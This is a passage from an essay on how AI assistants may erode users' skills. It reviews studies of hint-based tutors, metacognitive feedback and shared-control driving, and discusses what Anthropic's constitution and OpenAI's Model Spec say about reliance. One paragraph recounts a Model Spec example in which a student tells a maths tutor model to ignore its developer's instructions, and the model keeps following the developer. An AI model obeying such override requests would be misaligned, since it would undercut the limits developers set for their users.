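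Richardson and colleagues propose measuring success with a "process audit", in which a person gets a problem that lacks the information for a single answer and the assessor records whether she notices. The assessor may also change a fact halfway through, dispute her answer, or bring the problem back weeks later to see what she has carried forward. Someone who reaches a worse answer by a fuller process can score higher. To compare two designs, the researchers would also look at how people do on new problems without help, whether their confidence matches their accuracy, and how well they revise their own work. These measures cover more of what Ines can do than a quiz would. The researchers describe the evidence on such assistants so far as limited and mixed.

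Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, would hand much more of the work to AI. They think expertise is moving from doing the work to "orchestrating" AI, which means guiding it, assessing what it produces and answering for the result, even when the person couldn't have produced it alone. They think people should keep their judgment, including the ability to tell good work from passable and excellent from good, and the willingness to make amends when something goes wrong. One of them watched his eight-year-old daughter make a song in an afternoon with two AI programs, and a friend asked whether she had learned anything. Rousse and Scapini think she had, because she practised noticing when the lyrics failed to express what she meant, even though she didn't learn to compose.

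A designer could test this ability by giving an analyst five credit reports of different quality and asking her to rank them and explain the order. Very little output would be lost, since the AI still does the writing. Developing such judgment is harder. Matuschak notes that people often work out what they want by doing the task, and Rousse and Scapini acknowledge that AI may be eroding the junior jobs in which people used to develop judgment. They propose apprenticeships in which experienced mentors bring AI into a beginner's training in ways that build her judgment. Somebody has to pay for the mentors and for the beginners' slower work, so some output is still lost at the start of a career.

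Kevin Crowston, whose model of deskilling distinguished the support agents from the medical coders, would have people keep a short list of skills regardless of what AI can do. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, reports his examples of these "non-negotiable" skills: verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. His reason is that people have to be able to account for their actions. Such a list is easy to test and takes fairly little effort to maintain. Under it, Ines could forget how to build a cash-flow table as long as she could still check one.

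### Whether cognitive sovereignty adds anything to autonomy

Someone who wants to keep part of the work has to know which part she is doing. Konigsberg, in *Cognitive Sovereignty*, argues that chatbots make this hard to know, because their answers come in fluent language that fits the user's own question and are easily mistaken for her own thoughts. Klein and Klein had used the term "cognitive sovereignty" in 2025 for the goal of intellectual independence. Konigsberg defines it as the capacity to remain the author of the process by which one reaches one's conclusions, and divides it into three abilities:

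- noticing when a tool is doing one's reasoning instead of supplying material for it
- staying actively engaged in how one's judgments form, including the evidence and the doubts
- telling a conclusion one has reasoned out from one that one has absorbed and then approved

Konigsberg describes a policy analyst who has an AI draft a position paper, checks the arguments, finds them sound and approves them. She has used her judgment well, but she may be unable to build the same arguments herself.

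Konigsberg argues that this goes beyond intellectual autonomy because the usual threats to autonomy, such as propaganda and peer pressure, are visible, while a chatbot's influence isn't. That contrast is weak because philosophers have long counted hidden manipulation as a threat to autonomy, and people often fail to notice propaganda too. Three cases better test whether the two ideas differ.

Suppose Paul reads the AI's analyses for so long that he takes them for his own thinking, and would be upset to learn otherwise. He lacks the first and third of Konigsberg's abilities. He also lacks autonomy, because he can't endorse on reflection a delegation he doesn't know about. The construct explains how he lost his autonomy, but it doesn't identify a separate loss.

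Ines, by contrast, hands over both the tables and the conclusions, knows exactly what she has handed over, and is content. She is autonomous and keeps the first and third abilities but gives up the second. If she has lost anything, it is the practice of judgment, which the arguments about skill and character already cover. Konigsberg accepts that deliberately adopting an AI's reasoning can be rational for someone competent to assess it.

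In the last case, an analyst notices everything, reasons everything through and disagrees with the AI's rating, but her manager makes her submit it. She has all three abilities but no say in which rating she submits. Konigsberg's version of sovereignty concerns only what goes on in a person's head, so it doesn't cover this problem.

People need two of the three abilities in cognitive sovereignty to delegate autonomously, and the third belongs with skill, so the term doesn't name a new value. It is still useful to designers because awareness of who did the thinking is easier to measure than autonomy. For example, a designer could show a lawyer a brief she wrote with an AI tool a week earlier, ask which arguments were hers, and compare her answers with the software's log of what it wrote.

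But designers could pass that test without improving anyone's skills. A program that printed the AI's sentences in blue would let the lawyer identify them without making the output worse, but it wouldn't make her any better at writing a brief.

Konigsberg acknowledges that nobody has a measure of cognitive sovereignty yet, and offers only indirect evidence for it. Fernandes and colleagues had people use ChatGPT to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test, in studies of 246 and 452 participants. People scored three points above the norm but overestimated their own scores by four points, and those who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately. Konigsberg interprets this as a failure to tell one's own reasoning from the AI's. But participants were estimating how many answers were right, so they may have known which reasoning was the AI's and trusted it too much.

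The same doubt applies to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. On a task beyond the AI's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct conclusion than those who did not. A consultant can accept a wrong answer while knowing that the AI produced it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and is used in training them. Its standard for dependence is: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic treats the case differently if the person has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

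This standard is close to the definition of autonomy, applied to delegation. It protects a skill only when the user wants the skill or would want it on reflection. Ines can hand over her tables. Paul gets his finished report too, unless he says he is trying to learn the job or gives Claude reason to infer that relying on it is bad for him. Ines loses no output under this standard, while Paul would lose some speed if either exception applied.

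Anthropic would struggle to tell whether it had succeeded, because nobody can observe what a person would endorse on reflection. The closest measure would be to let users work with the AI for six months, test them without it, show them the results and ask whether they are happy with how much they handed over.

In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Shany objects that Anthropic explains little about how it uses the constitution to train Claude. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the constitution's sentence about reliance affects what Claude does. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends.

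OpenAI puts more weight on who controls the model's behaviour. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* combines fixed rules with defaults that users and developers can override. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that OpenAI's models should "empower users to make their own best decisions", partly by clarifying their assumptions and giving critical feedback. This protects users' choice and, to some extent, their judgment, but leaves open whether they should be able to carry out their decisions themselves.

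OpenAI updated the Spec on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the main changes concern teenagers, false premises in users' questions and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. None of the changes listed is about users' skills, though people need to know what a model can't do before they decide what to hand over to it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". That aim resembles Illich's and has the same gap, because wide access to a tool doesn't make anyone able to work without it.

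Both companies also give businesses that build products on their models a large say in how the models behave. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, gave the example of a maths tutor whose developer had told the model to give hints instead of answers. When a student told it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, the model was supposed to follow the developer. Anthropic likewise lets businesses restrict what Claude does for users, although it keeps some protections that they can't remove. An instruction to produce only finished reports looks like an ordinary restriction of this kind, so if the fund gave that instruction, Paul might not get a lesson even if he asked for one.

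The companies also offer separate modes for learning. Anthropic introduced one for universities in April 2025. OpenAI followed with Study mode in July, and Google with Guided Learning in August. In these modes, the model asks questions, gives hints and checks understanding before it moves on. The modes are slower to work with, and they protect skill only for people who choose them. At launch, users could switch Study mode off in the middle of a problem.

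Most of this was for students, but Anthropic also added a learning style to Claude Code, its programming tool. In this style, the model writes most of a program and leaves marked gaps for the user to fill. This suits a workplace better than a tutorial does, because the program still gets finished. But somebody has to choose the gaps. The user learns little from filling in the easy parts, while the parts that teach the most may take her a whole afternoon.

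### Who may withhold an answer

A tool that gives Ines a hint when she has asked for a finished table overrides her choice for her own good, which philosophers call paternalism. The designer could reply that he hasn't interfered with her, since nobody has a right to a particular product, just as a chess coach does his pupil no wrong by refusing to suggest moves during a game. That reply is fair if Ines can use a different program, but if the fund allows only this one, she effectively has to make the table herself.

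A tool that always answers can fail her in the opposite way. Suppose Ines decides on Monday to build one table a month by hand, but on Thursday evening she is tired and asks the AI to build it. Konigsberg draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished between having a desire and wanting to have it. A smoker can crave a cigarette and wish that she didn't. If Ines's request is like that craving, a tool that grants it satisfies a passing wish and undermines the goal she set on Monday.

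But Thursday's request may be a deliberate exception, because a client is waiting. The AI can't tell from the words "build the table" whether it is. It could briefly remind her of Monday's plan and then do what she asks. A tool should probably go no further than that with someone who understands the skill and has decided what she wants from it.

Paul's case is harder, since he doesn't know what he is missing. John Stuart Mill thought that if someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg later developed this idea as "soft paternalism", under which others may step in to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary, but must then let the person go ahead. A tool could help Paul make an informed choice by offering him a short case to work through alone and showing him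 how he did. If he still wants finished reports after seeing the result, soft paternalism gives the designer no reason to withhold them.

Withholding answers isn't always paternalistic. Aviation regulators want pilots to practise flying by hand for the sake of the passengers, and the fund can ask Ines for a monthly table because it needs someone who can catch the AI's mistakes. An employer may ask its staff to do many things they would rather not do. But if the skill no longer protects the output or someone else's interests, this justification ends and the objection to paternalism applies in full.

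Designers can combine these considerations in several ways.

| Arrangement | What Ines gets when she asks for a table | Whom it suits | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by default, with a learning mode to switch on | The table | People who already know that they want to practise | Paul never switches it on |
| Hints by default, with answers on request | A hint, then the table if she insists | People who haven't thought about it | Users learn to ask twice |
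| The tool asks about her aim and remembers it | Whatever she chose for this kind of task | People who want to keep some skills and not others | Her answer goes out of date |
| She commits herself in advance | A hint, with a delay before she can change the setting | People who know that they give in under pressure | A real emergency |
| Hints only | A hint | Students who signed up for a course | Adults who didn't agree to it |

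Defaults can strongly influence what people do. Madrian and Shea reported in 2001 that when an American company began enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically, participation rose from about half to 86 percent, although anyone could opt out. A default in an AI tool would probably have less effect, because an analyst who keeps getting hints notices every time and can usually change the default by typing one sentence, whereas a new employee can ignore her pension for years. Such defaults may influence people most when they barely notice the effort involved, as with the charge of a few cents that seemed to halve requests for help in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

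Optional learning modes preserve users' choice, but they probably attract mainly the people who need them least, like those who ignored the AI in the fractions experiment. Comparing users who chose a learning mode with users who didn't would therefore overstate its benefit.

Asking users about their aims seems the best of these options for a general tool that adults use at work, as long as it doesn't ask too often. If Ines made 60 requests a day and spent ten seconds answering such a question each time, she would lose ten minutes a day. One question for each kind of task, repeated every few months, would take almost no time. Asking would also tell a model like Claude whether people want to be able to do a task themselves, which Anthropic's standard depends on and people rarely volunteer. But saying yes doesn't commit Paul to anything. He may mean it and still ask for the finished report an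 hour later, so he may also need to commit himself in advance.

### Who would pay for friction

A developer who adds friction risks losing users, because someone who gets a hint from one chatbot can get the answer from another in seconds. How much the developer loses depends partly on how customers pay. A developer who charges for each request loses income when people do more for themselves. One who charges a flat monthly fee saves computing costs when they do, until they become able enough to cancel. In the longer run, both can charge more to customers who can no longer do the work without them.

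Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment, and that it doesn't want Claude to be like this. The company also writes that Claude is central to its commercial success, and that failing to help usually has downsides. A company can sincerely hold all these views, but a customer who wants to know whether a tool preserves skill would be wise to ask for an independent test.

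Employers may not recover the time they spend on a worker's skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool with friction takes an extra 100 hours of the fund's time a year for the two years Paul is learning, and that his skill then saves whoever employs him 75 hours a year. If he stays for ten more years, the fund spends 200 hours and saves 750. If he leaves after two more years, it saves only 150, a net loss of 50 hours, and his next employers get the rest of the savings. The skill is well worth acquiring, but the fund has no reason to spend the time unless it expects to keep him.

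The economist Gary Becker argued in *Human Capital* (1964) that workers pay for this kind of general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. Paul could in principle offer to earn less in exchange for slower, more instructive work. But he is unlikely to know how much he is failing to learn, or to find a manager willing to treat the lost hours as training.

Janet Rafner and Jacob Sherson, of Aarhus University in Denmark, propose a framework for "hybrid intelligence" that would make the loss of skill visible. According to Communications of the ACM, organisations would track human capacity alongside productivity and profit, much as some track their carbon emissions. The framework would protect the capability of a whole workforce, and Rafner says the goal is for people to move up the value chain. The comparison with carbon is a good one because some of the harm from lost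 skill also falls outside the firm that causes it.

Their success measures, as the magazine describes them, include employees' confidence in using AI and whether they feel safe speaking up. Feeling safe speaking up bears directly on whether people can challenge the AI's output, but confidence could rise while unaided skill falls, as Mehta described among designers. A firm that adopted the framework would do well to add regular unaided tests, as Caosun and Aral suggest. Moving people up the value chain also assumes that there is work further up that the AI can't do better.

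Even an accurate measure of skill wouldn't by itself give companies a reason to preserve it. Companies that report their emissions still emit unless a tax, a rule or a customer gives them a reason to stop. For skill, the pressure could come from professional bodies that make unaided practice a condition of a licence, from clients who insist on it, or from unions. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which film and television companies can't require writers to use AI software. Writers may still use it if the company agrees, so the contract protects their authority over their own work but leaves them responsible for maintaining their skill. If writers who refuse the software are slower, the companies bear part of the cost, at least until they next hire writers and can favour faster ones.

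## Tests of tools built to keep the user's skill

A client or professional body that wanted to require tools that preserve skill would first need to know which tools do. Finding out means measuring how well people perform with a tool, how well they perform later without it, and how well similar people who never had AI perform.

Suppose Paul scores 80 out of 100 on credit reports with a new tool and 60 without it. If trainees who learned by hand also score 60, the tool has improved his work without harming his skill. If they score 50, he has learned more with the tool than he would have by hand. If they score 70, he has learned less, even if the tool is much better than the chatbot he used before. A designer who compares the new tool only with that chatbot can't tell these cases apart.

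### Hints instead of answers in a Turkish school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, took all three measurements with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. A journal published the trial in 2025. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, then the students practised on problems and took a closed-book exam on similar ones. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

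During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, which was OpenAI's GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, instructed to act as a maths tutor. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and window but had much longer hidden instructions. These included the correct solution to each problem, directions to offer step-by-step hints without giving the answer away, and what the education website Edutopia quotes as "teacher input on common student mistakes", with advice on how to respond.

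Compared with the group without AI, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. So the hints prevented almost all the harm, but students with GPT Tutor learned no more than those who had only a textbook.

Higher practice scores have little value in a school, because nobody needs the answers. At work people do need the output, so if Paul could hand in much better reports while learning as much as he would by hand, the fund would have a strong reason to buy the tool. But it couldn't easily build one like GPT Tutor, which had the correct solution in advance, because nobody has the correct solution for a company that no analyst has assessed yet.

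Those solutions also make the trial harder to interpret. GPT Base gave the correct answer only 51 percent of the time, so students who copied from it often copied mistakes. They may have done badly in the exam because they skipped the practice, because they learned wrong methods, or both. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the chatbot had the correct solutions and gave them to anyone who asked, but people who had access to it still did worse unaided than people who didn't. Wrong answers are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and a current model could still do some harm even though it would make far fewer mistakes in school maths.

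The students misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as everyone else. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than the others, when they had done about the same. A tool that gives hints might likewise protect Paul's skill but leave him overestimating it.

### Showing people what they have handed over

A tool can tell people how much they are relying on it, instead of withholding answers. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) call such messages metacognitive feedback, from metacognition, the psychological term for thinking about one's own thinking. In August 2026 they tested this feedback on 704 people in the UK, who practised on ten fraction problems and then did six more without help.

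Everyone except a control group had an AI assistant during practice. It gave guidance by default and a complete answer only when someone explicitly asked for one. In the feedback group, a short message after each problem described how the person had just used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice on the next problem. A bar also showed how the work had been split, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The messages never told people to ask for less help.

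Maier and colleagues also tested rewarding people with points, which had no cash value. A correct answer earned ten points if the person had used no help or only guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the whole answer. Another group had both the feedback and the reward.

| Group | People | Problems on which they asked for the answer | Correct in practice | Correct unaided |
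|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | n/a | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues compared the two groups that received feedback to the two AI groups that didn't. In their statistical model, feedback lowered the odds of asking for an answer by 53 percent and raised the odds of solving an unaided problem by 51 percent. The second effect looks smaller in the raw scores, at about one extra correct answer for every three people.

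The evidence for both effects is borderline. Maier and colleagues had planned one-sided tests, which detect a change only in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. Two-sided tests, the usual standard, would give about 0.052 and 0.060, both just above the 0.05 threshold for significance.

It is also unclear how much harm there was to prevent. When working unaided, the group given AI alone scored three points lower than the group without AI, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of 0.3 SD, so it could well have missed a loss of 0.2 SD, the size Liu and colleagues found in their larger fractions experiment.

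The assistant itself may have limited the harm. Fewer than 40 percent of the people with AI only ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61 percent of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' experiment said they had used it mainly for answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly put people off. If so, giving hints by default and answers on request works better than one might expect when users can so easily learn to ask twice. But Maier and colleagues also told people in advance that they would be tested without AI, which gave them a reason to practise, while Liu and colleagues removed the AI without warning.

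Feedback mainly reduced repeat requests for answers. About the same share of people asked for at least one answer with feedback as without it. But after asking for one answer, people without feedback asked for the next one too in 70 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent for people with feedback. Feedback didn't make people detectably better at predicting their own test scores, so it may have changed their behaviour by making them feel watched. If so, the effect could wear off in someone who sees the same kind of message every day for a year.

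People who had the feedback did no worse in practice than people with AI only, and the only extra time they spent was reading a few lines after each problem. They could still have any answer they asked for. That makes feedback a good fit for someone like Ines, who has decided which skills she wants to keep and may not notice when she stops practising them. Maier and colleagues think general-purpose assistants could offer it by default. For example, an assistant could mention that it has solved five problems of the same kind this week and offer some practice on the step the user keeps skipping.

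The reward was less successful. People who had it used the assistant on 77 percent as many problems as people with AI only, but when they used it, they still usually wanted the whole answer. They also seemed to ask for guidance less often, although they lost no points for doing so. Their unaided scores were the lowest of all five groups, though not by enough to show that the reward did harm. When Wu and colleagues charged for help, people also requested it less often, with no clear gain in unaided accuracy. Charging for help may lead people to use an AI less, but not teach them to use it well.

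### Steering a learner towards useful practice

Feedback leaves users to find good practice themselves. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had a computer find good practice for people learning to drive in a simulator.

In ordinary shared control, a computer blends the driver's steering, throttle and brake with what an expert would do. If the expert's share is 0.8, and the driver turns the wheel 10 degrees where the expert would turn it 20, the computer steers as if the wheel had been turned 18 degrees. A novice gets safely round the bend and may never learn that her own steering would have put her off the track.

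Proximal State Nudging takes its name from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", which covers what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. It works as follows:

1. The computer estimates the "learnability" of each state the car can be in, meaning its position, angle and speed. Learnability is the score a learner could expect from that state with help, minus the score she could expect without it, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. On an easy straight she does well either way, so learnability is low. In a skid that help can't correct she does badly either way, so it is low there too.
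2. From the car's current state, the computer works out several short routes.
3. It gives each route the score w₁ × (average learnability) + w₂ × (task reward), where the task reward measures how good the driving is. In the driving studies both weights, w₁ and w₂, were 0.5.
4. It steers towards the route with the highest score, and then plans again.
5. It reduces its help where learnability is high, by multiplying the expert's share by (1 − learnability). With a learnability of 0.75, a share of 0.8 falls to 0.2, so the learner mostly feels the effect of her own steering.

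Suppose the fastest line through a bend has a task reward of 0.9 but a learnability of only 0.2, while a wider line has a reward of 0.6 and a learnability of 0.7. Averaging the two values gives the fast line 0.55 and the wider line 0.65, so the computer steers the driver along the wider line. The driver loses some time but practises a harder turn.

The formula estimates learning indirectly, on the assumption that people learn most where help makes the most difference. That won't always be true. An expert with 80 percent of the control can get a beginner through almost anything, so a bend far beyond the beginner's ability may also count as highly learnable.

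Srivastava and colleagues first tried the method on simulated students, which were programs learning to land a spacecraft in a simple game. After training, these programs landed better unaided than programs that had practised alone. The researchers then tested 60 people, mostly university students, 30 of whom learned to race and 30 to parallel park. In each study, ten people practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with ordinary shared control and ten alone. The computer's estimates of learnability came from other novices and stayed fixed, so the method didn't adapt to each person's progress as it had with the simulated students.

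The racers drove two laps unaided, practised for two laps, and then drove two more unaided. Those who practised with Proximal State Nudging improved their lap times about five times as much as those who practised with ordinary shared control. Those who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more than either group, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice and improved less in smoothness and in how closely they followed an expert's line. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the racers who practised alone concentrated on speed and neglected other aspects of good driving.

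People who had used Proximal State Nudging improved more at parking than those who had practised alone or with ordinary shared control. The differences were clear mainly when people parked from an angle they hadn't practised, where the gain was more than seven times that from ordinary shared control. During practice, the Proximal State Nudging group had less than 60 percent as many collisions as people who practised alone, but more than people with ordinary shared control. One possible reason is that every option in the parking study had the same task reward, so the computer chose where to send the learner by learnability alone.

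The gain was seven times as large partly because people learned so little from ordinary shared control. With only ten people in each group, a study has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 1.3 SD or more, and it tends to exaggerate the ones it finds. The paper's title refers to "skill atrophy", but the participants were novices, and the researchers tested them within the hour. The results are therefore about acquiring a skill and don't show whether the method would preserve an experienced driver's skill.

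The learners improved their lap times somewhat less than people who never had help, but their safety improved much more. Crashing in a simulator is harmless, but on a real road the added safety would be well worth the smaller improvement in speed.

The method also lets the computer, rather than the learner, choose which difficulties she faces. Srivastava and colleagues warn that people in shared control may be unable to tell their own inputs from the computer's corrections. Someone taking a driving lesson will probably accept this, but a commuter would have reason to object if her car took a harder route to build her skill.

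Srivastava and colleagues think the idea could extend to programming, where an assistant could write a single word, a line or a whole function, depending on what would teach the user most. For Paul, the equivalent would be to leave him the rows of the cash-flow table where help changes the result most. But the computer needs to score many attempts with and without help before it can estimate learnability. This would be slower for loans, because a simulator can score a lap in minutes but it may take years to find out whether an analyst was right about a loan.

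### When users want the answer

A tool that withholds answers can't protect people's skills once they stop using it. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can demotivate weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system. They also cite a 2026 study by Kapoor and colleagues, which tested AI teaching assistants with optional guardrails, as evidence that users may bypass the restrictions when an unrestricted assistant is available. The Turkish students probably had little chance to switch assistants because they used GPT Tutor in class on laptops supplied for the trial, whereas Paul has another chatbot on his phone.

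*Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) compared two chatbots meant to help instructors improve their teaching. The Socratic version drew out the instructors' own ideas by asking questions, and the "narrative" version gave long explanations. Each instructor tried both, typing a median of 160 words to the Socratic chatbot and 106 to the narrative one. They more often credited the Socratic chatbot with helping them learn, but those who wanted an immediate answer preferred the narrative one.

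These results show engagement, not skill, since people can type more without learning more. They do suggest that questions needn't take longer than answers. The Socratic chatbot's replies had a median total of 431 words per person, compared with 1,765 for the narrative one. At 240 words a minute, that saves over five minutes of reading, which is more time than most people need to type 54 extra words. But the questions probably take more effort. Maier and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in an experiment on creative work. An AI that asked people questions instead of generating ideas for them maintained the quality of their ideas and their sense of owning them, but felt like harder work.

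Many trials change both the questions and the availability of answers, so it is difficult to say what makes a good question. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) avoids this problem by randomly assigning students who are revising essays to one of two chatbots, neither of which may write or rewrite the text. One has a single instruction to act as a tutor. The other, MAIKE, breaks the essay down into its arguments, scores it, draws on a pool of critical questions and reviews each revision. This is a fair test of whether structured questioning beats ordinary tutoring, but it can't show whether the students would have learned as much alone, because both groups have a chatbot.

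### Doing better than practice without AI

GPT Tutor and metacognitive feedback both left people about as skilled as those who had never used AI. Maier and colleagues call doing better than this "a further challenge". They cite a 2026 study of programming courses by Bassner and colleagues whose title describes the same pattern: "Less stress, better scores, same learning". In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the people who chose to ask for hints also roughly matched the control group.

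For an employer, it may be enough that people learn as much with the tool as without it. If Paul does, and his reports are better in the meantime, nobody has lost anything. But someone who wants to become more capable would only reach the same level more comfortably.

Some tools have done better, including the instructor-designed ones at 19 universities. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested 274 people on maths problems. Those who got help written by ChatGPT gained 17 percent, compared with under 2 percent for those who got no help. The gain from ChatGPT's help was not significantly larger than the gain from hints written by human tutors.

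Whether a tool builds skill therefore depends partly on what help people would have had without it. The control group in Turkey had a textbook, notes and a lesson from a teacher just before they practised, and GPT Tutor's users only matched them. It is much easier to outperform people who practise maths with no help. Similarly, a good AI tutor might teach Paul a lot if the fund would otherwise leave him alone with the accounts, but add nothing if Ines has an hour a day to teach him.

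The most impressive test compared an AI tutor with good teaching. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard built a physics tutor that, according to The Hechinger Report, was told to keep its messages to a few sentences, give away only one step at a time, and encourage students to try for themselves before it revealed the answer. Maier and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that such a tutor can outperform a class in which students solve problems together with a teacher's feedback, which is much better instruction than most trainees get at work.

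Gains like these may not last or spread to other material. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied maths practice that required students to get three problems right in a row. The requirement led more students to do so, but on its own it didn't improve their scores on a later test. Those scores rose when the researchers added an AI tutor, but the gain was only marginally significant and mostly concerned material from one exercise the students had practised.

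### Working days without AI

None of these trials tested how well professionals do their own jobs without AI. For people who already have a skill, the simplest protection is to do some of the work without AI on a fixed schedule, as airlines do when they have pilots fly by hand and as one dosimetrist did with her weekly plan. Nobody compared her with colleagues who did no such practice, so a hospital can't learn from her example how much is enough.

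The Polish endoscopists got regular practice on their days without AI, yet their unaided detection still fell. Nobody had planned those days as training, but if the fall was real, working without AI some of the time isn't enough by itself to preserve skill.

One possible reason is that an endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out. People in the fractions experiments saw the correct solution after every problem, so they could learn from their mistakes. A hospital could test whether this matters by having doctors work some days without AI and randomly assigning some of them to a review afterward, in which the AI marks what they missed in the recordings.

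Days without AI also reduce the quantity or quality of work more than feedback does. In a hypothetical example, an analyst finishes five reports a day with AI and one by hand. One day a week without AI would reduce her weekly output from 25 reports to 21, or by 16 percent. In medicine, working without AI may harm patients. If AI raises a doctor's detection rate from 28 to 34 percent, roughly the improvement in the pooled trials, about six in every 100 patients she examines without it will have a missed adenoma that AI would have helped her find.

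The risk to patients when clinicians practice without AI depends on whether someone can check the work before it takes effect. A dosimetrist can plan a treatment by hand, compare it with the AI's version and use the better one, so her practice takes up hospital time but doesn't harm the patient. An endoscopist would have to examine the patient again to make the same comparison.
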